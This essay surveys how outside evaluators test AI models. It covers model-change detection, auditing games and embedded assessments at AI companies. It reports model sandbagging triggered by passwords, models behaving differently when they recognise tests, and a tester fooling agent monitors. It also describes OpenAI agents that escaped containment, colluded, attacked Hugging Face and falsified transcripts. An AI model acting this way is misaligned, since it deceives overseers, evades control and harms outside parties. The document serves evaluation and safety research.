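Researchers mostly test models through the API, where they can control the settings. Most of the public uses a chatbot, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that API tests don't capture what those users encounter. Of the seven companies that Abraham and Bucknall found offering both an API and a chatbot, none disclosed which dated model snapshot its chatbot used.

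*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce chatbots' behaviour with the settings available through their APIs. Outsiders can't inspect several layers between the model and the user, including the software that chooses a model for each request, retrieves documents, controls tool use and edits the answer. A researcher who can't switch these layers off one at a time may report a flaw in the model when the company had changed only the instructions given to it.

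The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so a refusal rate measured on one doesn't apply to the other. Hosts may also quantise a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, which can change its answers. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose the precision it used. It served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. A Groq customer can therefore inspect the published weights and still not know exactly what is producing the answers.

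One host, Replicate, shows that a much firmer link between the tested model and the deployed one is possible. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, and customers can still call old versions by their hashes. An evaluator who records a hash in March can use it in September and, if she trusts Replicate, expect a bit-identical copy of what she tested. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that technical limits don't explain why other companies lack such a link.

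That conclusion is largely right, although a hash of the weights would verify less for a closed frontier product, because a company like OpenAI would also need hashes for its filters, standing instructions and routing rules. The company could still publish the weights' hash in its system card and return the same hash with each API response without revealing anything useful about the weights. Outsiders would then have a precise claim that an auditor with inside access could check against the company's servers.

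### Retired models

Facchini audited four models in September 2025 but could repeat the audit on only one a year later. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the pay-per-use service that the first audit relied on. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so an evaluator with enough hardware could still run it.

The replacements were poor substitutes for the originals. DeepSeek's older model favoured elite graduates mainly by giving them more money, while its successor favoured them mainly by funding them more often. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 34 percentage points, and the gap in amounts among funded founders shrank by about two-thirds. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly disappeared.

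Companies give customers notice before retiring a model, but the notice is short compared with how long people rely on a test. The stated minimum periods ranged from nothing to six months. In both cases where Facchini could compare the policy with the notice given, customers got three months instead of six. These cases were Mistral's retired model and the OpenAI model from the repeated audit. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the audited model on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case.

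These periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the company will announce changes. One author coded the 43 passages with the help of a language model, so another reader might classify some of them differently, but the coding table is public.

A host sometimes keeps a model running after its developer has retired it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it on Bedrock until 10 September, 143 days later. For Cohere's Command R, the gap was eleven months. Evaluators can still test an old model during this period if they know it is available and allow for the host's own filters and settings. They also can't tell from a developer's retirement notice whether customers are still using the model elsewhere.

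### Obstacles during a test

An evaluator with a working account and a current model may still be unable to finish a test. If she has 3,000 questions and a limit of 500 a day, and the company updates the model after three days, half of her answers will come from each version and her overall score won't measure either one. Besides such updates, Brundage and colleagues list software faults that appear only after a benchmark has run for hours, very large models that time out before answering, and new reasoning settings that are introduced without warning and break the test's assumptions.

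Some companies also restrict the settings that make results repeatable. Language models pick their words partly at random, and researchers usually reduce this randomness by setting a control called temperature to zero. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* found one provider that accepted only 0.6. With that provider, a researcher who later gets a different answer needs to repeat the test many more times to tell whether the model has changed or the difference is due to chance.

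Chatbots are even harder to test. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether chatbots give different health advice to different people, and whether they start agreeing with a patient who, for example, keeps playing down chest pain. The researchers invented patients who varied in location, browsing history and beliefs, but they couldn't find out which of these signals the chatbots used, or reliably reset a session to a clean state. Terms of service, usage limits and systems for detecting automated users prevented large-scale testing. The chatbots also changed without version identifiers, so nobody could have repeated the study on the same system.

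Gorijavolu and colleagues don't report how often each company's product blocked them, so readers can't use their account to compare companies. It does show that a product's public release helps a researcher little if she is allowed to use it only by hand, one conversation at a time.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

A company can also close a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Terms of service commonly prohibited the methods, such as jailbreaking, that had exposed flaws in released models, and made no exception for honest research. The review found an appeals process for suspended users at only three of the seven companies.

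Researchers have reportedly lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Some researchers chose less sensitive subjects to reduce the risk of losing access. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account that a company could close.

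This evidence comes from the reviewers' own experience and informal talks with colleagues. It leaves out people too worried to start, and it can't show how often companies suspended researchers. Longpre and colleagues themselves noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But an evaluator who uses the same account for all her work has reason to be cautious even if suspensions are rare.

Some companies have since relaxed their rules. After seeing a draft of the review, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to some academic work on model safety. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic began paying researchers who found jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous requests, and that Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed the flaws properly. It also notes that no major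 developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

Abraham and Bucknall, who want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking, found that six of the nine companies they examined still had terms in 2026 that might restrict it. Cohere's terms were the clearest, prohibiting use of the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Even if Cohere's earlier permission for researchers to try to break its model still applies, they are not allowed to measure how well the model performs.

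OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. A company could stretch such a clause to cover benchmarking, but a university that sells no models would have a good argument that the clause doesn't apply to it. Abraham and Bucknall scored both kinds of clause the same way, so their figure counts companies whose terms could deter an evaluator, though only some of those terms would forbid the work.

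Anthropic enforced a clause of this kind in the summer of 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Its terms prohibit customers from using its models to develop competing products, and Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it used the API for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements, according to Crouse (2025) in *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

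OpenAI was a direct competitor, so the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic would treat a university or nonprofit the same way. A greater concern for evaluators is that Anthropic, which owned the model, also decided which tests counted as safety work. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, but also on prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse material, which an independent safety evaluator would want to test too.

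## Experiments on detecting changes and on testing with less access

Outsiders can often tell from a model's answers alone that a company has changed the model behind an API, usually for less than a dollar per check. To do this, they need a trusted record of how the original model behaved, and a change they detect may be harmless. Other experiments have measured what evaluators miss when they can't train a model further or look inside it. Deeper access helped in some of these experiments, but evaluators who had it still made many mistakes.

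### How model equality testing works

Because a language model's word choice is partly random, two different answers to the same question don't show that the model has changed. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial hosts of two open-weight models and to their own copies of the same models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because the hosts used different hardware and software. An evaluator therefore has to compare many answers statistically.

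Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method with four steps:

1. Collect reference answers. The evaluator sends a set of prompts to a version she trusts, which can be a copy of published weights or the same API at an earlier date. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers to each.
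2. Collect new answers to the same prompts from the API she wants to check, using the same settings.
3. Compute the distance between the two sets. For any two answers to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The distance is the average count for pairs within the reference set, plus the average for pairs within the new set, minus twice the average for pairs with one answer from each.
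4. Compare the distance with chance. She mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two sets and computes the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, she concludes that the model has changed.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 6 positions on average, two new answers also agree at 6, but a reference answer and a new answer agree at only 5. The distance is then 6 + 6 - (2 × 5) = 2. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

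Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantised or altered to leave a hidden watermark in their text. The test's median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The test also detected further training, even when the researchers had trained the model on code and tested it with Wikipedia prompts. Training on one subject tends to alter answers on others, so the test is useful to an evaluator who can't guess what a developer has changed.

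In summer 2024 the researchers checked 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the results with any of the hosts before publication.

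The test can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the test flagged one host's Mistral model every time. The host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model only about a fifth of the time.

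### Providers that recognise tests or mix models

A dishonest provider could learn to recognise an evaluator's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Equality testing makes this easier because it repeats each prompt about ten times. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test sends each prompt once and takes its prompts from ordinary conversations. For each prompt, the evaluator generates 100 answers on her own copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among them by how unexpected its words are. The ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest if the API serves the same model, so ranks that bunch together probably mean it serves a different one.

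This test reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It also detected training on harmful questions and answers within the first pass through the data. But it mostly missed quantisation to 8-bit precision, which matters less for safety than the other two changes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test works only for open-weight models, because evaluators need their own copy of the model.

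A provider can also answer some requests with the genuine model and the rest with a cheaper substitute. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit version of the model, equality testing did no better than chance. They also tried asking models to identify themselves, but a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually changed the answer.

Detecting a mixture is even harder because honest hosts run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) set the older tests' thresholds high enough to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, equality testing and the rank-based test then had no measurable chance of detecting that 10% of the answers came from a different model.

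The API-TAIL method uses the fact that an honest host's settings affect all its answers, whereas a substitute model affects only some. The evaluator measures how improbable each answer is under her own copy of the model, finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. She flags the service if there are more of these than honest settings would produce.

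The researchers collected 143,955 responses in all. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest and used ordinary settings. The method's power to detect 10% substitution was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type.

The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such case, its power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the older release. A developer that introduces an update gradually creates this kind of mixture. A silent update that reaches everyone at once should be easier to detect because it affects every answer.

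### Checking closed models

For closed models, an outsider can use only the developer's own API as a reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that customers who buy access through a reseller can use to check whether they are getting the model they paid for. The test consists of factual questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even if the answer is wrong, while other models give different answers.

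The evaluator first has the official model generate obscure questions and stores those it answers consistently, along with its answers. She then asks the model these questions again to measure how often its answers change. Finally, she puts the same questions to the API she is checking and calculates whether its answers differ from the stored ones more often than the official model's inconsistency would explain.

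Fang and colleagues tried the knowledge test on five models with six combinations of role instructions, temperature and added documents. The knowledge test and equality testing both caught all 60 substitutions. In 30 trials with no substitution, the knowledge test raised no false alarms, while equality testing raised them in 29 because the instructions and settings had changed the wording of the answers. In a larger trial with 16 models, the knowledge test detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price range or a cheaper one. A check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

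An evaluator can check whether the developer itself has changed a model by comparing the API's current answers with its earlier ones. When Fang and colleagues did this, all 16 models stayed consistent for seven weeks. By the ninth week, answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B differed from its earlier ones 7.8% of the time, up from 1.7%. After about six months, the researchers checked 11 models again, and ten still matched. The disagreement rate for the other, Z.ai's GLM-5, had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

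The test has drawbacks for safety work. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a more expensive model, because a stronger model may know the answers that the weaker one knew. Real updates usually replace a model with a stronger one. The test is also designed to ignore changes in instructions and precision, which suits a customer checking a reseller, but a safety evaluator needs to know if the developer has rewritten the standing instructions. The test could also miss a developer training a model to refuse less often, since that might not affect the model's recall of facts such as boiling points.

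*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is sensitive to almost any change in a model. The evaluator sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. The evaluator repeats this about ten times on each occasion and compares the averages between occasions. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

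The researchers monitored 189 live API endpoints every hour for more than four months. Fireworks had the highest rate of likely changes, at about 2.2 a year for each endpoint. In the earlier interval model, a system that changed this often and was checked once a year would spend about 60% of its time changed and unchecked. But the method can't distinguish retraining from a routine software upgrade, so many of these changes may not have mattered for safety. Fireworks also mostly hosts other companies' open-weight models, which it has less reason to retrain than a developer has to retrain its own.

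Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned the probabilities this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes another method that uses only the first token of each answer, which any API returns.

| Method | What the evaluator needs for comparison | Size of one check | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
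| Model equality testing | Published weights or saved answers | About 250 answers | Yes, with saved answers |
| Rank-based test | Her own copy of the model | 100 answers | No |
| API-TAIL | Her own copy of the model | 200 answers | No |
| Knowledge test (KBF) | Answers from the official API | 105 to 681 questions, ten per request | Yes |
| Log probability tracking | The API's own earlier probabilities | About 10 one-token answers | Only if the API returns probabilities |

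### What a detected change means

All these methods require querying the model, so none would have worked when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. An evaluator who expects to lose access can prepare by saving a set of the model's answers. If she loses only her special access, she can use the saved answers to check the public product, but not the version without safeguards. If the whole service goes down and later returns, she can check whether it behaves as before. With Fable 5, she could have looked for evidence against Anthropic's statement that the weights were unchanged, although the new safety filter might have affected some answers.

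Detecting a change doesn't show that the model has become more dangerous, because a model that starts refusing more harmful requests has also changed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on a programming test, which is only a moderate relationship. It is therefore best to treat a detected change as a trigger for repeating the safety tests.

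A negative result also applies only to the prompts the evaluator used, and a backdoor may leave every ordinary answer unchanged. At the usual 5% threshold, an evaluator who checks an unchanged model every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. She can reduce that chance by using a stricter threshold or repeating any positive test before she contacts the developer.

Developers could provide much stronger evidence than these tests do. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can certify what program and weights they are running. With these, customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the API provider. Using one reduced output by less than 3% for a small model handling 64 simultaneous requests. *DiFR* (2025) describes another approach, in which the provider and the inspector use the same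 random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). The computation is then almost repeatable, so an inspector who holds the weights can check individual answers. Either approach could supply much of the missing chain of custody, but only if the developer agrees to use it.

### What evaluators miss with less access

Confirming that a model is unchanged doesn't help if the original evaluation missed a flaw. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing what the objective was. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

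This suggests that deeper access can matter a great deal, but only one team had to work without it, so its failure may partly reflect the team's skill or luck. The three successful teams had both weights and training data, so the comparison can't show which was more valuable. This matters because developers may be willing to provide only one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators the harder problem of identifying which of five models were sandbagging. A team led from UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI trained the models. Two did badly on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could make them look suspicious.

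In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal signals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly labelling all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

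These scores understate how useful deeper access was. The investigators had some white-box access in the first phase, and their probes gave a correct warning about one sandbagging model. But the probes also reacted to the honest models' odd habits, and the team couldn't tell which warnings to trust. Training was a much better way to measure ability. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model.

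Such training also improved some of the honest models, so it was unreliable for detecting sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon may not need to detect sandbagging. She can train the model briefly on similar tasks and then measure what it can do. This requires what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging.

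Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in *AuditBench* by having an AI agent investigate them. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and taught them not to confess. The agent tried each set of tools 16 times on each model. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the hidden behaviour, which is a generous standard.

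With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Some helped with the easier models, but one that altered the target's internal signals to try to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

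These results don't show that a public chatbot is enough for an audit. The best "black-box" tools required control over the format of the conversation or the opening words of the model's reply, which public chatbots don't give their users. The tools also helped only when the second model generated many inputs automatically. When the agent used the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Tight query limits could therefore prevent an evaluator from benefiting from these tools, even if she is allowed to use them.

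Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some white-box tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. It sometimes ignored the tool, couldn't separate useful signals from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right guess. A more capable agent or an experienced human might do better, so the low scores are partly due to the agent's limitations.

### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which gives evaluators another reason to want deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators should assume this recognition affects every black-box result. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it could pass the evaluation and then behave differently with customers.

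Apollo's best evidence comes from its work with OpenAI on o3, in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Reasoning about being in a test therefore reduced covert actions, and an outsider who couldn't edit the model's reasoning could not have shown this.

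Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview had recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned the possibility in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with test recognition in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

In at least some tests, models have since become far more likely to voice suspicion that they are being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases.

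A simple calculation shows how much evidence an evaluator could lose this way. Suppose she runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. If the model never suspected a test, she could be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour was below about 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 960 of them and would always behave well when suspicious, only the other 40 would be evidence of how it behaves when it isn't suspicious. Her upper limit for the rate of misbehaviour when it isn't suspicious would be about 7%. The o3 result suggests that the real effect is smaller, because that model sometimes took covert actions even when its reasoning mentioned a test.

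*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors train probes to predict from a model's internal signals whether it is in a test or in real use. If the probes do better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently in tests. An auditor could treat this as a warning even if every answer looked safe, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the information, since a model may detect that a prompt looks artificial without changing its behaviour.

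Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model, versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools and the model's internal signals. If a developer can suppress test recognition in its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo also proposes parity, under which outside evaluators would get the same kinds of access the developer's testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from these changes, but Anthropic's use of such methods supports Apollo's argument that they are useful.

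Developers object to giving outside groups deep access mainly because of security. Each group with access is another target for attackers, and a developer can't recover secrets once someone has copied them. Apollo replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but leaves the details to future research. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms", isolated places for analysing sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see it but take no part in competitive decisions. Neither is foolproof. In the July accidents at UK AISI and Irregular, agents attacked real systems. These accidents weren't thefts of secrets, but they show that specialists can misconfigure a test environment.

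The objection is more persuasive against giving evaluators a copy of the weights than against most of what Apollo requests. An evaluator could use an interface to train a model on one example, edit its reasoning or suppress a particular internal signal while the weights stay on the developer's servers. She would have to trust that the interface connects to the right model and carries out her instructions. The developer could let an auditor check this on site.

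### How far the results apply to closed frontier models

Studies of change detection differ in how well their evidence applies to closed models. Fang and colleagues tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so their method works on closed systems. But they mostly tested whether it could tell one model from another, which is easier than noticing that a developer has slightly retrained the same model. Chauvin and colleagues tested very small changes, but on open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. They also monitored live services, but had no list of real changes to check their results against.

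Model size can also affect whether a test works. Cai and colleagues found that equality testing had a power below 0.2 at detecting 8-bit versions of smaller models, but worked better on larger ones. This gives some hope that it would work on frontier models, though their developers put filters and routing software between the model and the user, which the laboratory tests didn't include.

The auditing games are harder to generalise from. Both sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' final game and the main set of AuditBench models came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that was well behind the frontier by 2026. The researchers trained the flaws into these models deliberately. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary greatly with the training method and it is unclear whether tools that find implanted behaviours also find ones that arise naturally.

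In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the model to have the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when they had taught the behaviour through documents describing it. Its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared when they had used example conversations and the stronger method of training the model not to confess. Since success depends this much on training even when the underlying model is the same, it isn't safe to apply these percentages to a different and more capable model.

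The direction of the error is also unclear. Taylor and colleagues note that a real sandbagging model might reveal its plan in its reasoning, which would make it easier to catch than theirs. But it might also resist attempts to bring out its abilities, and one example might not be enough to restore its performance.

The failures in these experiments probably generalize more widely than the success rates. Taylor and colleagues showed that a model can defeat black-box testing by imitating a weaker one, and a more capable model should be able to do this at least as well if its developer trains it to. An evaluator with only black-box access therefore can't rule out sandbagging when a model scores low. It is less certain that training with a single example would work as well on frontier models, and evaluators would need to try it to find out.

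## Trials of longer and repeated access inside AI companies

Most outside evaluators still test a model through an API in the weeks before its launch. During 2026, METR and a few partners tried working inside the companies instead. METR also tried assessing whole companies over a stated period, whether or not they were about to release anything. The evaluators learned things they could not have learned from outside. But the visits were short and months apart, and the companies still decided how much of the evidence to make public.

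### Testing the monitors from inside

Anthropic's staff use AI agents for research and programming, and the company runs monitoring programs that check the agents' actions for harmful behaviour. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing the part of an agent trying to get past some of these monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. According to METR's *Updates* list, one researcher from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research carried out a similar three-week test at OpenAI.

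At both companies the testers found weaknesses in the monitoring that the developer had not known about, and at Anthropic the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. An AI agent would have found this much harder, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The human tester planned in private notes, whereas current models have to do their hard thinking in text that monitors can read. If the monitors had covered the notes too, they would have caught the tester almost immediately. This is fairly reassuring about the models of March 2026, but not about a later model that could plan without writing anything down.

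METR described one of the flaws at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is a good argument for giving evaluators internal access. The trial was small, with one person examining a subset of the monitoring systems, and METR planned a follow-up only tentatively. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public account describes no procedure for cases where the company refuses to act.

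### Four companies in one exercise

The work at Anthropic also fed into METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

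It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have made it able to withstand a serious effort by the company to shut it down.

None of the companies had the right to approve the text of this report, so they had less control over it than over METR's earlier ones. Each could still leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its own non-public information. All four stayed, but if a future edition covers only three companies, readers won't be able to tell whether the fourth never took part or left after seeing its results.

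Each company could also redact or anonymise information about itself, and METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations led it to contest few redactions, avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, and leave out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions it describes sound minor, but outsiders have to rely on its account, and METR calls this kind of decision a subjective judgement.

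### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

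The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July, but spent six because OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the first return visit they could ask how the company had put its datasets together, and on the second they received a more complete set of transcripts. The extra time also let them correct a mistake that they would probably have published after a two-day investigation. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators thought it referred to a phase of some joint project until they learned on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

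Six days of access still left large gaps. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its remediation plans. The investigators could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

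OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the visit. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR used about $400,000 of free API credits in its experiments. It acknowledged that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an incident, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

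### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. These reviews require less access than an embedded assessment because the reviewers mostly judge an argument the company has already written. For its March 2026 review, METR received the unredacted text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

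These reviews can be unfavorable to the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR's October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report was more mixed. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing material withheld from the public, METR also had a lower opinion of the company's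 monitoring than it would have formed from the public evidence alone.

The redactions made Anthropic look better, whatever its reasons for them. An outsider who read only the public version of the risk report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and only a reviewer with the full text could have warned them.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability is also likely to become outdated quickly, because the company is working to make its models more capable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one new internal model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. METR's review covered the position in July, and by the time it was published, its main reason for reassurance applied to models that were no longer Anthropic's best.

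### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's research data

METR's second risk assessment exercise of the year ran from 12 August to 29 October and covered only Anthropic. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

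Access to unreleased models changed the estimate somewhat. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR calculated a higher figure, 1.9, from benchmark scores because it included newer models that were still internal. The two figures are compatible, since METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but anyone working only from released models would have seen an older and slower part of the trend.

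Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his two reasons: the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere was part of METR's concern. But after the longest examination of the year, the public got a conclusion and very little of the evidence for it.

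### How old the findings were

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* opens with an assessment window, the dates to which its findings apply, so readers can work out how stale a finding is.

| Exercise | Period or date described | Published | Age of the newest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company risk report | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May | 64 days |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 26 June to 13 July | 26 August | 44 days |
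| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | As of 21 July | 22 October | 93 days |
| Review of Anthropic's August report, misalignment section | As of July | 20 October | About three months |
| AI-assisted research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | 5 November | 7 days |

The findings in the four-company report were already nine weeks old when it was published, and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in the meantime. If a system changes materially every two months on average, as in the earlier interval model, there is about a 35% chance that it stays the same for 64 days. METR expected its findings to become outdated and warned that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust in the coming months. Less than four months after the assessment window closed, hundreds of agents at one of the four companies were coordinating an attack that nobody had authorised. This supports the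 warning, whether or not it counts as a rogue deployment in METR's sense.

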